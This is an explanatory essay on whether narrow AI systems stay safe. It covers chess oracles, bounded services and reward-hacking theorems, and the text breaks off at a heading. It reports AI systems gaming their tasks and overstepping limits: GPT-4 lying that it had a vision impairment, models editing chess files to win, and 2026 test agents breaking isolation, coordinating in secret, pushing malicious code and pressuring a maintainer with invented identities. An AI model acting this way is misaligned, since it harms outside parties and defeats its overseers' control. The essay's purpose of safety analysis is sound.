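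One answer was that safety depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the world. Chess is easy for machines and isolated from the world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a large company is hard and involves the world at every step. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This shows that a system could do it, but is not enough to show that the system was safe. The answer also leaves open how hard a task must be, or how much it must involve the world, before it becomes dangerous, and another participant admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold.

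Another reply looked at the system rather than the task. A chess program plans only chess moves because people can describe the space of moves completely and give the program no other way to win. A person told to win at chess would get a copy of Stockfish rather than learn the game, and a general AI might reason the same way.

Suppose someone asks the oracle how to beat a grandmaster. It cannot write out a complete plan, because the plan would need an answer to every possible reply. A commenter suggested that a sensible oracle would give advice such as "open with the queen's pawn, then come back and ask again". But an oracle that looks for the plan most likely to work must also allow for its user making a mistake. So it might tell the user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that his opponent knows about an affair, and would do his best to lose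 gracefully. Both pieces of advice are short texts, so the interface permits either.

Another participant pointed out that, because a full plan is so long, an oracle asked for something complicated can report that it found no plan, run out of time or memory, propose a plan in which some other system does the reasoning as events unfold, or ask for regular updates and give one instruction at a time. The first two outcomes are useless. The other two are safe only if the system that reasons as events unfold is safe, and calling the arrangement an oracle does not make it so. A chess engine already works by the last method, giving one action for each new position, but its actions are limited to moves on a board, while the oracle's could be anything that one can ask a person to do.

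Participants also discussed whether a beginner with a chess book written by God could beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player. One was sure that Carlsen would win, because a beginner can't calculate or memorise well enough to use the advice. Another pointed out that a God who could predict Carlsen perfectly would need only half a page, listing the moves to play. The moves would all be legal, and hardly any of the page's value would come from general knowledge of chess.

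A commenter argued that penalising the oracle for computation would not keep it to chess, whether the penalty was high or low. If the penalty is high, the oracle does best by telling its user to hand the problem to some other powerful system. If it is low, the oracle finds good moves and then adds precautions, such as lobotomising the opponent before the match. This argument depends on the oracle having a great deal of knowledge about the world and no goal except winning. The commenter thought that accepting only chess moves as output would be a simple remedy in the case of chess.

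Ngo was asking what people could do safely with some AI that they are able to build. He did not dispute that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous even at chess. His examples answer the question for chess by showing that the dangerous oracle is not the only way to beat a grandmaster. They also show that the task "beat a grandmaster" doesn't tell us whether a system is safe, because an engine and an oracle can have the same task and differ completely in what they can output and what they can compare.

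### Optimising for a bounded task

If the danger lies in the range of things a system can compare, it matters whether strong optimisation tends to widen that range. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that it can narrow it. A racing car and a bus are each bad at the other's job because they were designed to be good at their own. In the same way, he says, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. Skills that are unnecessary for a task take up memory and computation, so an optimiser that takes this into account will remove them.

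Drexler requires that the objective be limited in space, time and scope, and that it penalise both resource use and effects outside the task. Developers who want a more limited system can set the price of computation above its real price. Devising a strange and harmful plan takes computation, so a system built under these conditions may not have enough to devise one. He also argues that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

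Optimisation that penalises resource use removes a seemingly off-task skill unless the skill's contribution to the score outweighs the penalty. Suppose developers score a chess program by its wins in a hundred games, minus one point for each unit of memory it uses, and a component that models human moods takes up two units. If the program plays only copies of itself, the component wins no games, and removing it raises the score by two. If the opponents are nervous humans and the component brings five extra wins, removing it lowers the score by three. Optimisation can therefore preserve a skill that helps in ways the developers didn't intend.

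The penalty on off-task effects is meant to deal with that, but someone has to recognise an effect before they can penalise it. Drexler suggests using models trained to predict what people would approve of. That may help with bribery, but it would have helped less on Hall Lane, where each route was unobjectionable.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised other doubts in a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. The optimisation Drexler describes mostly happens during development, while the usual worry is about systems that keep learning or planning once they are in use. A trained system with access to a memory might plan in ways its developers never set up. Shah also expected that broad systems trained as a whole would eventually outperform collections of specialised ones, which would give developers a reason to build them. Part of this has happened with language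 models. One broadly trained model can now translate, write code and play chess, and people often get a narrow service by giving a broad system narrow instructions.

Another difference between development and use is that developers can usually reset a simulation and discard a candidate that does badly, whereas nobody can reset the world in which the finished system acts. The system may also have no way to check its parameters, and if it is itself an optimiser, its goal may differ from the one its developers selected for. Selecting hard for good results in the simulation does not remove this problem.

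In the discussion under Shah's summary, Donald Hobson objected that the box is "full of holes" and that people cannot tell what counts as a hole. Another reader asked whether AlphaZero, if its training continued, would ever decide to break out and get more computing power. He thought it could become far better at Go without doing so. Even if enough search eventually found a sequence of moves that crashed the program, he expected crashes long before anything like an escape.

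Shah's explanation was that competence takes practice. A system's first attempt at escape would probably fail and earn no reward, so training would push it away from trying again. Hobson replied that an intelligent system can get a new plan right first time. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation, which would play perfect chess as soon as it knew the rules. Shah answered that nobody has any idea how to build something like AIXI. Shah's explanation seems right for AlphaZero, because its training taught it nothing about computers that it could use in a first attempt. A language-model agent, however, has read about files, servers and chess engines, so it does not have to learn to cheat by trial and error.

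Wei Dai, another participant, asked why limits on a service should carry over to the plans it produces. A planning system could finish on time and within budget and still output a plan to cure cancer that involved killing everyone. Shah agreed that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan, and thought people would notice them more easily there, though he couldn't say exactly why. The racing car is a poor comparison for this case because it has no output that somebody else might carry out.

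### Considering an option before choosing it

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) sets out the conditions an AI must meet before it would rationally try to take over the world. He notes that they also apply to lesser acts such as interfering with shutdown. The AI must be able to plan, its plans must guide its behaviour, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must care about outcomes over a period long enough for the plan to work. Its search must also include the harmful plan, because a system can't choose a plan it never considers.

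Carlsmith describes two ways a search can miss such a plan. In the first, the AI would have rejected the plan anyway. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee does not think of taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would dismiss the idea if it came up. In the second, the AI would have chosen the plan but failed to think of it. An example is a burglar without a conscience who never notices that the old man next door would be easy to rob.

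More compute affects these cases differently. A longer search might lead the burglar to the flat next door, so a system that is safe only because it has overlooked a harmful plan may stop being safe. The person fetching coffee will go on rejecting world conquest unless its advantages and disadvantages change. The plan of bribing an opponent is outside AlphaZero's search space, so AlphaZero has neither overlooked it nor rejected it, and a longer search would not find it.

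Omohundro's premises leave out how an AI weighs costs and benefits. A robot that knows about its off switch and could block it with its arm might still let people turn it off, if resisting is likely to fail or if it places enough value on doing as they ask. In a 2025 restatement, Carlsmith distinguishes shaping an AI's options from shaping its motives, and compares the first to making crimes difficult and the second to teaching children that crime is wrong. A chess interface is an extreme case of shaping options, because it limits the program to chess moves whatever its motives are, as long as the program can't get around it.

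The condition covers only harm that a system plans. Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over only if it picks a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to a takeover. The navigation apps blocked Hall Lane without predicting that they would, so the condition doesn't cover that harm.

### The argument for narrow systems

The case for the safety of a narrow system can now be put as an argument from four premises:

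1. Nothing that the system can output is harmful in itself.
2. The system's search models nothing outside its domain, so it cannot prefer one output to another for its effects elsewhere.
3. The system's outputs, and the running of the system, have no harmful effects that the search leaves out.
4. The domain stays closed, meaning that nobody adds options, information or connections that would make one of the other premises false.

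The system therefore neither plans harm nor causes it by accident. The premises don't involve compute, so if they remain true, the conclusion holds even for a search a thousand times longer. Showing that the system will not plan harm doesn't require premise 3.

Premise 1 is about the outputs the software actually accepts, which may differ from those in the rulebook. If a bug lets a rook jump over a pawn, and the program's simulations contain the same bug, a longer search is more likely to find and use the jump. In chess, this means someone loses a game, but when a system outputs text or computer code, nobody can check every possible output, and reading one may not reveal what it would do. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century, who couldn't tell that it could cool a house.

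The problem with premise 2 is that designers choose a trained network's inputs and outputs but not everything it learns to represent. Drexler's point about absent information is the best defence of the premise. It works well for a program that has only played itself, but less well for one that has learned from human games, which carry some information about the players. It fails for a language model that outputs only chess moves. Such a model could in principle pick a move for reasons unrelated to the position, and experiments would be needed to show whether it does.

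Premise 3 is false of some systems that satisfy the first two fairly well, such as the route planners that blocked Hall Lane. Chess engines can also cause harm without planning it. Stockfish outputs legal moves and models only chess, yet a player who secretly consults it can cheat an honest opponent out of a prize.

Premise 4 depends on what people do, and they often have good reasons to open a closed domain. If somebody built an extremely good chess searcher, others would want to use it on problems outside chess and would give it the inputs and outputs it needed. Wei Dai made a similar objection to Drexler's picture of many separate, limited services. He asked what would stop someone from combining a service that makes plans with one that carries them out, and connecting both to the internet.

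## Systems that could do more than their designers thought

The case for narrow systems can fail even if nobody opens a closed domain, because the designers may have misjudged from the start what the system could do. This has happened with circuits, game-playing agents and language models, with consequences ranging from a stray radio signal in a laboratory to break-ins at other organisations.

### Circuits that used the room

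Unlike a chess program, a search that builds and tests physical circuits can select for side effects such as radio waves, because it scores each circuit on its measured behaviour. Evolutionary algorithms can work this way. They try a set of candidates, keep those that score well, make altered copies of them and repeat.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip so that it could tell a high tone from a low one. The algorithm found a working configuration that included a few cells with no wired connection to the output. When Thompson disabled those cells, the circuit did worse, so they must have been influencing the rest of the chip through some physical effect that its wiring diagram leaves out.

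*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising researchers, describes a similar experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25,000 cycles a second. Evolution could change only the settings of the switches that connected components, such as transistors, on a special board. They left out capacitors, which normally set a circuit's rhythm, to see what evolution would use instead. The score rewarded any output at all, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness.

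An evolutionary search produced a circuit with an almost perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was unstable. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. It scored well because the scoring program sampled only 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals were steady enough over that time.

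The search had no model of radio or the laboratory, only a score for each circuit it tried. This weakens the argument for narrow systems, which depends on the premise that a search cannot select an output for its effects outside its domain if it models nothing there. The premise is true of AlphaZero but not of a search that tests candidates in the physical world, where a candidate can score well because of effects that neither the program nor its designers represented.

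Measuring for longer or shielding the room from radio waves would presumably have lowered the radio's score, but neither would have removed every other physical influence on the circuit. Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of search may exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior". As Dharna and colleagues point out, the trick depended on using real hardware. A circuit in a simulator that leaves out radio waves has nothing to receive, but the simulator may have other flaws that a search can exploit.

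### Ways out of a simulator

StarCraft II is a computer game in which players command armies. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues (2019) used it to build a set of small battles for testing teamwork. A separate learning agent controlled each unit. In the first experiments without extra rewards for partial progress, the agents' rewards went up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight.

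Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that when the team looked at the battles, it found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled the units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over, and it was fairly good at the game.

The agents made only permitted moves, but the researchers had overlooked that the agents could leave and hand the battle to the software's built-in player. The agents did not need to represent that player to find this option, because training strengthens behaviour that leads to reward, regardless of why it does. Leaving was also easier to learn than fighting, which takes precise control of each unit and coordination between agents that learn separately. The researchers fixed this by changing how the software handled the boundary, so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

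Fixing one flaw in a simulation may leave others. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. At first the playground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers enclosed the space and penalised agents for going too far outside it. The agents then found weaknesses in the simulated physics. Seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

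A rule can also limit a system's options without anyone thinking of it as a limit. Researchers who train simulated two-legged robots to walk usually restart the simulation when the robot's body drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed this rule while searching for as many different ways of moving as possible, which they classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. In one, the robot fell over at once and slid forward on its hips, with both feet off the ground almost all the time. The researchers had assumed that a robot could not move forward this way.

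The mismatch can also run the other way, when the model used for the search includes options that do not exist. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the imitation from shooting, and it could even make fireballs disappear as they formed. These tricks do not work in the real game, so testing the agent there is enough to expose them. Testing in the real world would not have exposed Bird and Layzell's radio in the same way, because its trick worked there.

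### Language models told to win at chess

Unlike the agents in these simulators, a language model can use what it has read to describe an option before anyone has tried it. Dharna and colleagues recount an evaluation in which the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, studied whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers. GPT-4 could produce only text, so a researcher carried out its instructions. When a website required a puzzle meant to keep out robots, GPT-4 asked a worker on a site for odd jobs to solve it. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had provided the budget and the account and had suggested hiring somebody, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself.

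In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, had language models play chess against Stockfish. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that the models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer and accepts many commands besides chess moves. Some models used Stockfish to choose their own moves, and others overwrote the game's files.

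The models could write out their reasoning as they played. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) describes a game in which OpenAI's o1-preview, while losing, wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". The model then changed the file that recorded the positions of the pieces, and its opponent resigned. It had represented this option and compared it with playing on, whereas the StarCraft agents could have found theirs by trial and error alone.

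The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model. o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of them and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. The other models, including o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not try without hints from the researchers. According to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did try after additional prompts nudged them towards it, so they could evidently come up with an attempt. None of the models tested had much chance of beating Stockfish honestly, so the rates may not carry over to games that a model could win.

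The wording of the prompt can make a large difference. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) gave o1, o3-mini and R1 a written description of a game of noughts and crosses. The model plays X, and O already threatens to complete both diagonals. X can block only one, so it is bound to lose. The description includes the game's files and lists editing a file as an available action.

Malmqvist varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the task. With no system prompt, all three models chose a legal move every time. With a prompt stating that the player would "always find a creative way to win", o1 chose to edit a file in 63 per cent of trials, o3-mini in 80 per cent and R1 in 81 per cent. (These figures average about 75 per cent, slightly less than the 77.3 per cent in the paper's summary.) With a prompt instructing the player never to consider a move that would lead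 to losing, each model quit the game in more than half of its trials. Malmqvist described the game to the models but did not run it, so the results show only the models' stated choices.

Phan and colleagues found a similar effect in CheatBench, where agents can change real files. Their first prompt, by Dean Valentine, asked agents to beat the "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which could be read as an invitation to use an engine. When they changed one sentence to ask agents to demonstrate their chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply.

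Rates still differed widely between agents. The table gives the percentage of chess and Go games, taken together, in which each agent tried to cheat, and its average score across the benchmark's ten categories, which include writing, mathematics and programming.

| Agent | Chess and Go | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 46 |
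| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 34 | 70 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 78 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated every time in several other categories, so good behaviour at chess is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere. A model's behaviour in the same games can also depend on its harness, the software that connects it to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 50 per cent of games with its own developer's harness and 94 per cent with a general one. The general harness lowered Kimi K3's rate from 31 to 14 per cent.

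Phan and colleagues also compared older and newer models on four matched tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the planted opportunities for cheating less often than newer agents did, and were less likely to cheat when they found one. A newer agent may therefore be more dangerous with the same tools, because it finds more of its options and is more likely to use the bad ones.

Explicit reminders not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially across the benchmark, but they did not reliably stop it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. Limiting an agent to chess moves would be more reliable, but that isn't possible when the task requires a computer and a network.

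### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests of hacking ability. The agents' task was to break into computers, and they ran without some of the safeguards in the public versions of the models. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, Anthropic wrongly believed that its agents had none, and OpenAI had tried and failed to isolate its agents.

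#### AISI: access by design

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge that seven models attempted in 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer.

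AISI gives the number of runs and actions for two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
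| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The agents needed internet access to contact the project's maintainer, so the harm could not have happened without it. Access alone was not enough, because the agents had it throughout and took no such action in 112 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such an action in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent.

These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But some agents went outside the scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. No one had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

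The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for using accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used these, so what an agent could do depended partly on what earlier agents had done. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained line of activity.

The lack of incidents in the other five models is also weak evidence, because each had only about nine runs. A model with a 10 per cent chance of misbehaving in each run, independently of the others, would complete nine runs without an incident 39 per cent of the time.

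AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert and found no resulting harm in the outside world. It has since begun adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. It had no such monitoring in July. A human reviewer kept the malicious code out of the software project by refusing to accept it.

#### Anthropic: access by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a working connection, so this rate cannot be compared with AISI's.

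The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that helped run the tests. Claude had instructions to find a hidden piece of information, with no limits on where to look. It could model a break-in, but it mistook the real systems it came across for part of the exercise and didn't recognise that they belonged to someone.

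The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised a real company's system in all four of its runs, but never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing malicious software would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model also treated its targets as simulated for most of its run, but stopped when it realised it had broken into a system unconnected with the challenge.

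Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. That assessment fits the research model best. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the system was real, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, regardless of what it believed. Six runs in uncontrolled conditions are too few to show that newer models are safer.

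Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. It thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That remedy depends on the model following the prompt, unlike a reliable block on the connection.

#### OpenAI: isolation that failed

OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no direct internet access. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used previously unknown software flaws to get past this isolation and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for solutions to their test. OpenAI called this "a rather narrow testing goal", but it did not limit where they looked.

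OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were meant to work separately but found a way to leave messages for one another. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, which gave each agent options it might not have found alone. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know its significance. They repaired and rebuilt the affected system, but by 8 July agents had found another way to communicate and were back on the internet.

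The difficulty of the test contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed in their messages. The agents mainly responsible for the incident had also done an exceptional amount of reasoning, and OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer.

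Most of the agents had already obtained the test's answer by cheating. After reading about the test online, they believed that the grader would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, so they kept looking for a proper solution. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, so continuing the attack could not raise their scores.

Some agents found the messages and refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the instructions and software it uses around the model in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during training and evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that its current monitoring would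 have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

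## What can be proved about larger sets of options

Adding options cannot lower the best available score, because the old options remain. But when the score is a proxy, the true value of the chosen option can go up or down. For example, if a route planner limited to the motorway and the ring road gains access to the lane past the school, its best travel time falls, but the route it picks may be worse for the town. Adding an empty bypass instead would probably have been good for everyone.

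The true value cannot go down if the proxy ranks every candidate exactly as the true objective does. Few proxies do, and the mathematical work on the subject starts with the question of whether a weaker condition would be enough.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies by their expected reward J, which is the total reward a policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A proxy is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

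J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy can still be cruder than the true objective, since it may give the same score to two policies that differ in true value.

Adding policies to a set can make an unhackable proxy hackable, but never the reverse, because any two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order remain in the larger set.

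Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. This reward is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the two rooms are worth twice as much to the owner.

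A proxy that ignores differences between the rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy of one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the two rooms together are worth half a point less to the owner.

### What mixtures do

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. The results change if a system can also choose at random. The table gives values for three policies, A, B and C. The proxy assigns B and C the same value even though B is better, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable on these three.

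| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| A with probability 45%, otherwise C | 1.9 | 2.45 |

The last row is a mixture in which the system chooses at random once, at the start, and then follows A (with probability 0.45) or C (with probability 0.55) throughout. Its true value is 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.9, and its proxy value is 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.45. Switching from B to the mixture raises the proxy from 2 to 2.45 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1.9, so the same proxy is now hackable. Any mixture of A and C has this effect if the probability of A is above zero and below one half.

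Mixing B with C instead is safe. Those mixtures all have a proxy value of 2, so the proxy never ranks a worse one above a better one. Whether an infinite set of policies is safe therefore depends on which mixtures it contains.

The cleaning robot has the same problem under the reward that was safe before, which leaves out the kitchen. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time has a true value of 1.5 and a proxy value of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic has a lower true value, 1, but a higher proxy value, also 1.

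Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that "contains an open set", which roughly means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities one can nudge in every direction without leaving the set. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Simplifying a non-trivial objective in a way that changes its ranking of the policies therefore produces a proxy that is either hackable or trivial.

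The reason is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. Its value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The counts place each policy at a point, as on a map, and its value is like the height of an evenly sloping hillside at that point. If the true value rises to the north and the proxy rises to the north-east, a step east and very slightly south raises the proxy and lowers the true value. When steps in every direction are available, there is always a step that does this, unless the two slopes point exactly the same way. When the policies are a few separate points, there may be no two policies for which switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true value.

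Considering only good policies, on the assumption that a competent learner won't end up with bad ones, does not avoid this result. The set of policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score still contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that are nearly, but not completely, free of randomness.

#### Finite sets and a correction

Theorem 2, however, states that for any true objective and any finite set of policies, at least two of which have different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs a stronger condition, namely that the visit counts do not all lie on one line.

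A set of two policies is the simplest example of why the correction is needed. Suppose the true objective ranks the first policy above the second. A proxy that ranks them the same way is equivalent to the true objective, one that reverses them is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial. No other ranking is possible, even though the two policies meet the original condition.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Along the way, some pair of policies must switch order in the ranking, and just before the first switch, the pair ties. The reward at that point treats some policies as equal when the true reward doesn't, but it reverses no rankings, so it can serve as the proxy. If the visit counts all lie on one line, every pair ties at the same point, and the reward there is trivial. The correction is small and doesn't change the main conclusions.

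The theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, and this way of finding one starts from the true objective, which designers do not have. The proxy they wrote down may still be hackable.

A narrow system can also have infinitely many policies. A chess program has a short list of legal moves in each position, but if it can choose among them at random, its set of policies is infinite. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we can't safely assume a system rewarded for a narrow task will do nothing contrary to people's broader values. If those values are the true objective and the task reward is the proxy, Theorem 1 implies that the pair is hackable in any realistic case.

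#### How much hackability matters

I would not read that as a prediction of harm, and neither do they.

They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. In the three-policy example, a search that fully maximises the proxy will choose A, which is also the best policy under the true reward. The mixture does harm only if the search stops at it or if A is unavailable.

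The definition is also symmetric, so it counts cases that hardly matter. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, because switching from that policy to washing the dishes raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. A robot is unlikely to find the first policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple policies with a low proxy value and a high true value. A system may learn such policies early in training, which leads people to trust the proxy, and then do worse on the true objective as training continues.

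Later work uses definitions of reward hacking that are closer to what people fear. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy, such as the one already in use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under this policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. If B is the reference policy in the example, full optimisation leads to A and there is no hacking.

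Comparing fewer policies can rule out hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves this for a corrected proxy when the comparison includes only the reference policy and the policy that scores best on that proxy. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability on a large set, but it covers the switch from the reference policy to the best-scoring one, which is the only switch the designers intend to make.

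### Planning inside a learned model

Besides an objective, a system that plans ahead needs a model of what its actions will lead to, and that model can be wrong even when the objective is perfect. For example, the agent that learned to play Doom inside an imitation of the game found some tricks that worked only in the imitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea of hackability from rewards to a system's model of its environment. It keeps the reward fixed and compares the model with the real environment. The model is *exploitable* if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or one of the two rankings is trivial. As with rewards, restricting the set to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent exploitability.

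A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards but depends on the model in a more complicated way, so the earlier proof does not apply here. The new proof compares the slopes of the real value and the modelled value at each policy. If they rise in different directions anywhere in the open set, a small step in a suitable direction improves one and worsens the other. If they rise in the same direction throughout the set, the two rankings must agree everywhere. The same argument proves Theorem 1 for rewards.

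The guarantee for finite sets has no counterpart here. The paper's counterexample amounts to a robot that starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a green and a red button. Green pays one point in the first room and red pays one point in the second. Consider three policies:

- always press the button that pays
- always press green
- always press the button that doesn't pay.

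The buttons may also affect which room the robot is in next, and the robot's model has to predict this effect. Under every possible model, the first policy earns a point at every step, the third earns nothing, and the second earns something in between because the robot has an even chance of starting in either room. All models therefore rank the three policies in the same order, so no model can be safe while ranking them differently from reality.

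This example is harmless, since no model of those two rooms could mislead the robot about the three policies. But it shows that the conditions that guarantee a safe, cruder reward do not guarantee a safe, cruder model. It is an open question whether other conditions would guarantee one.

The paper gets a more useful result by ignoring small mistakes. It calls a model *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies that the model and reality rank in opposite ways, each by a margin of more than ε. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of what happens next, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. A model is safe in this sense as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

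H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If the tolerance ε is 1, the largest reward a single step can give, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model whose probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point is then safe for a horizon of 11 steps. Cutting the error to a hundredth of a percentage point extends the horizon to 101 steps, so a model must be a hundred times as accurate to plan about ten times as far ahead.

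This guarantee holds for every set of policies, however large. But δ is the model's largest error across all situations, including ones it never met in training. A model that is accurate almost everywhere but very wrong about one unusual manoeuvre therefore has a large δ, and the guarantee then covers little more than a step or two.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

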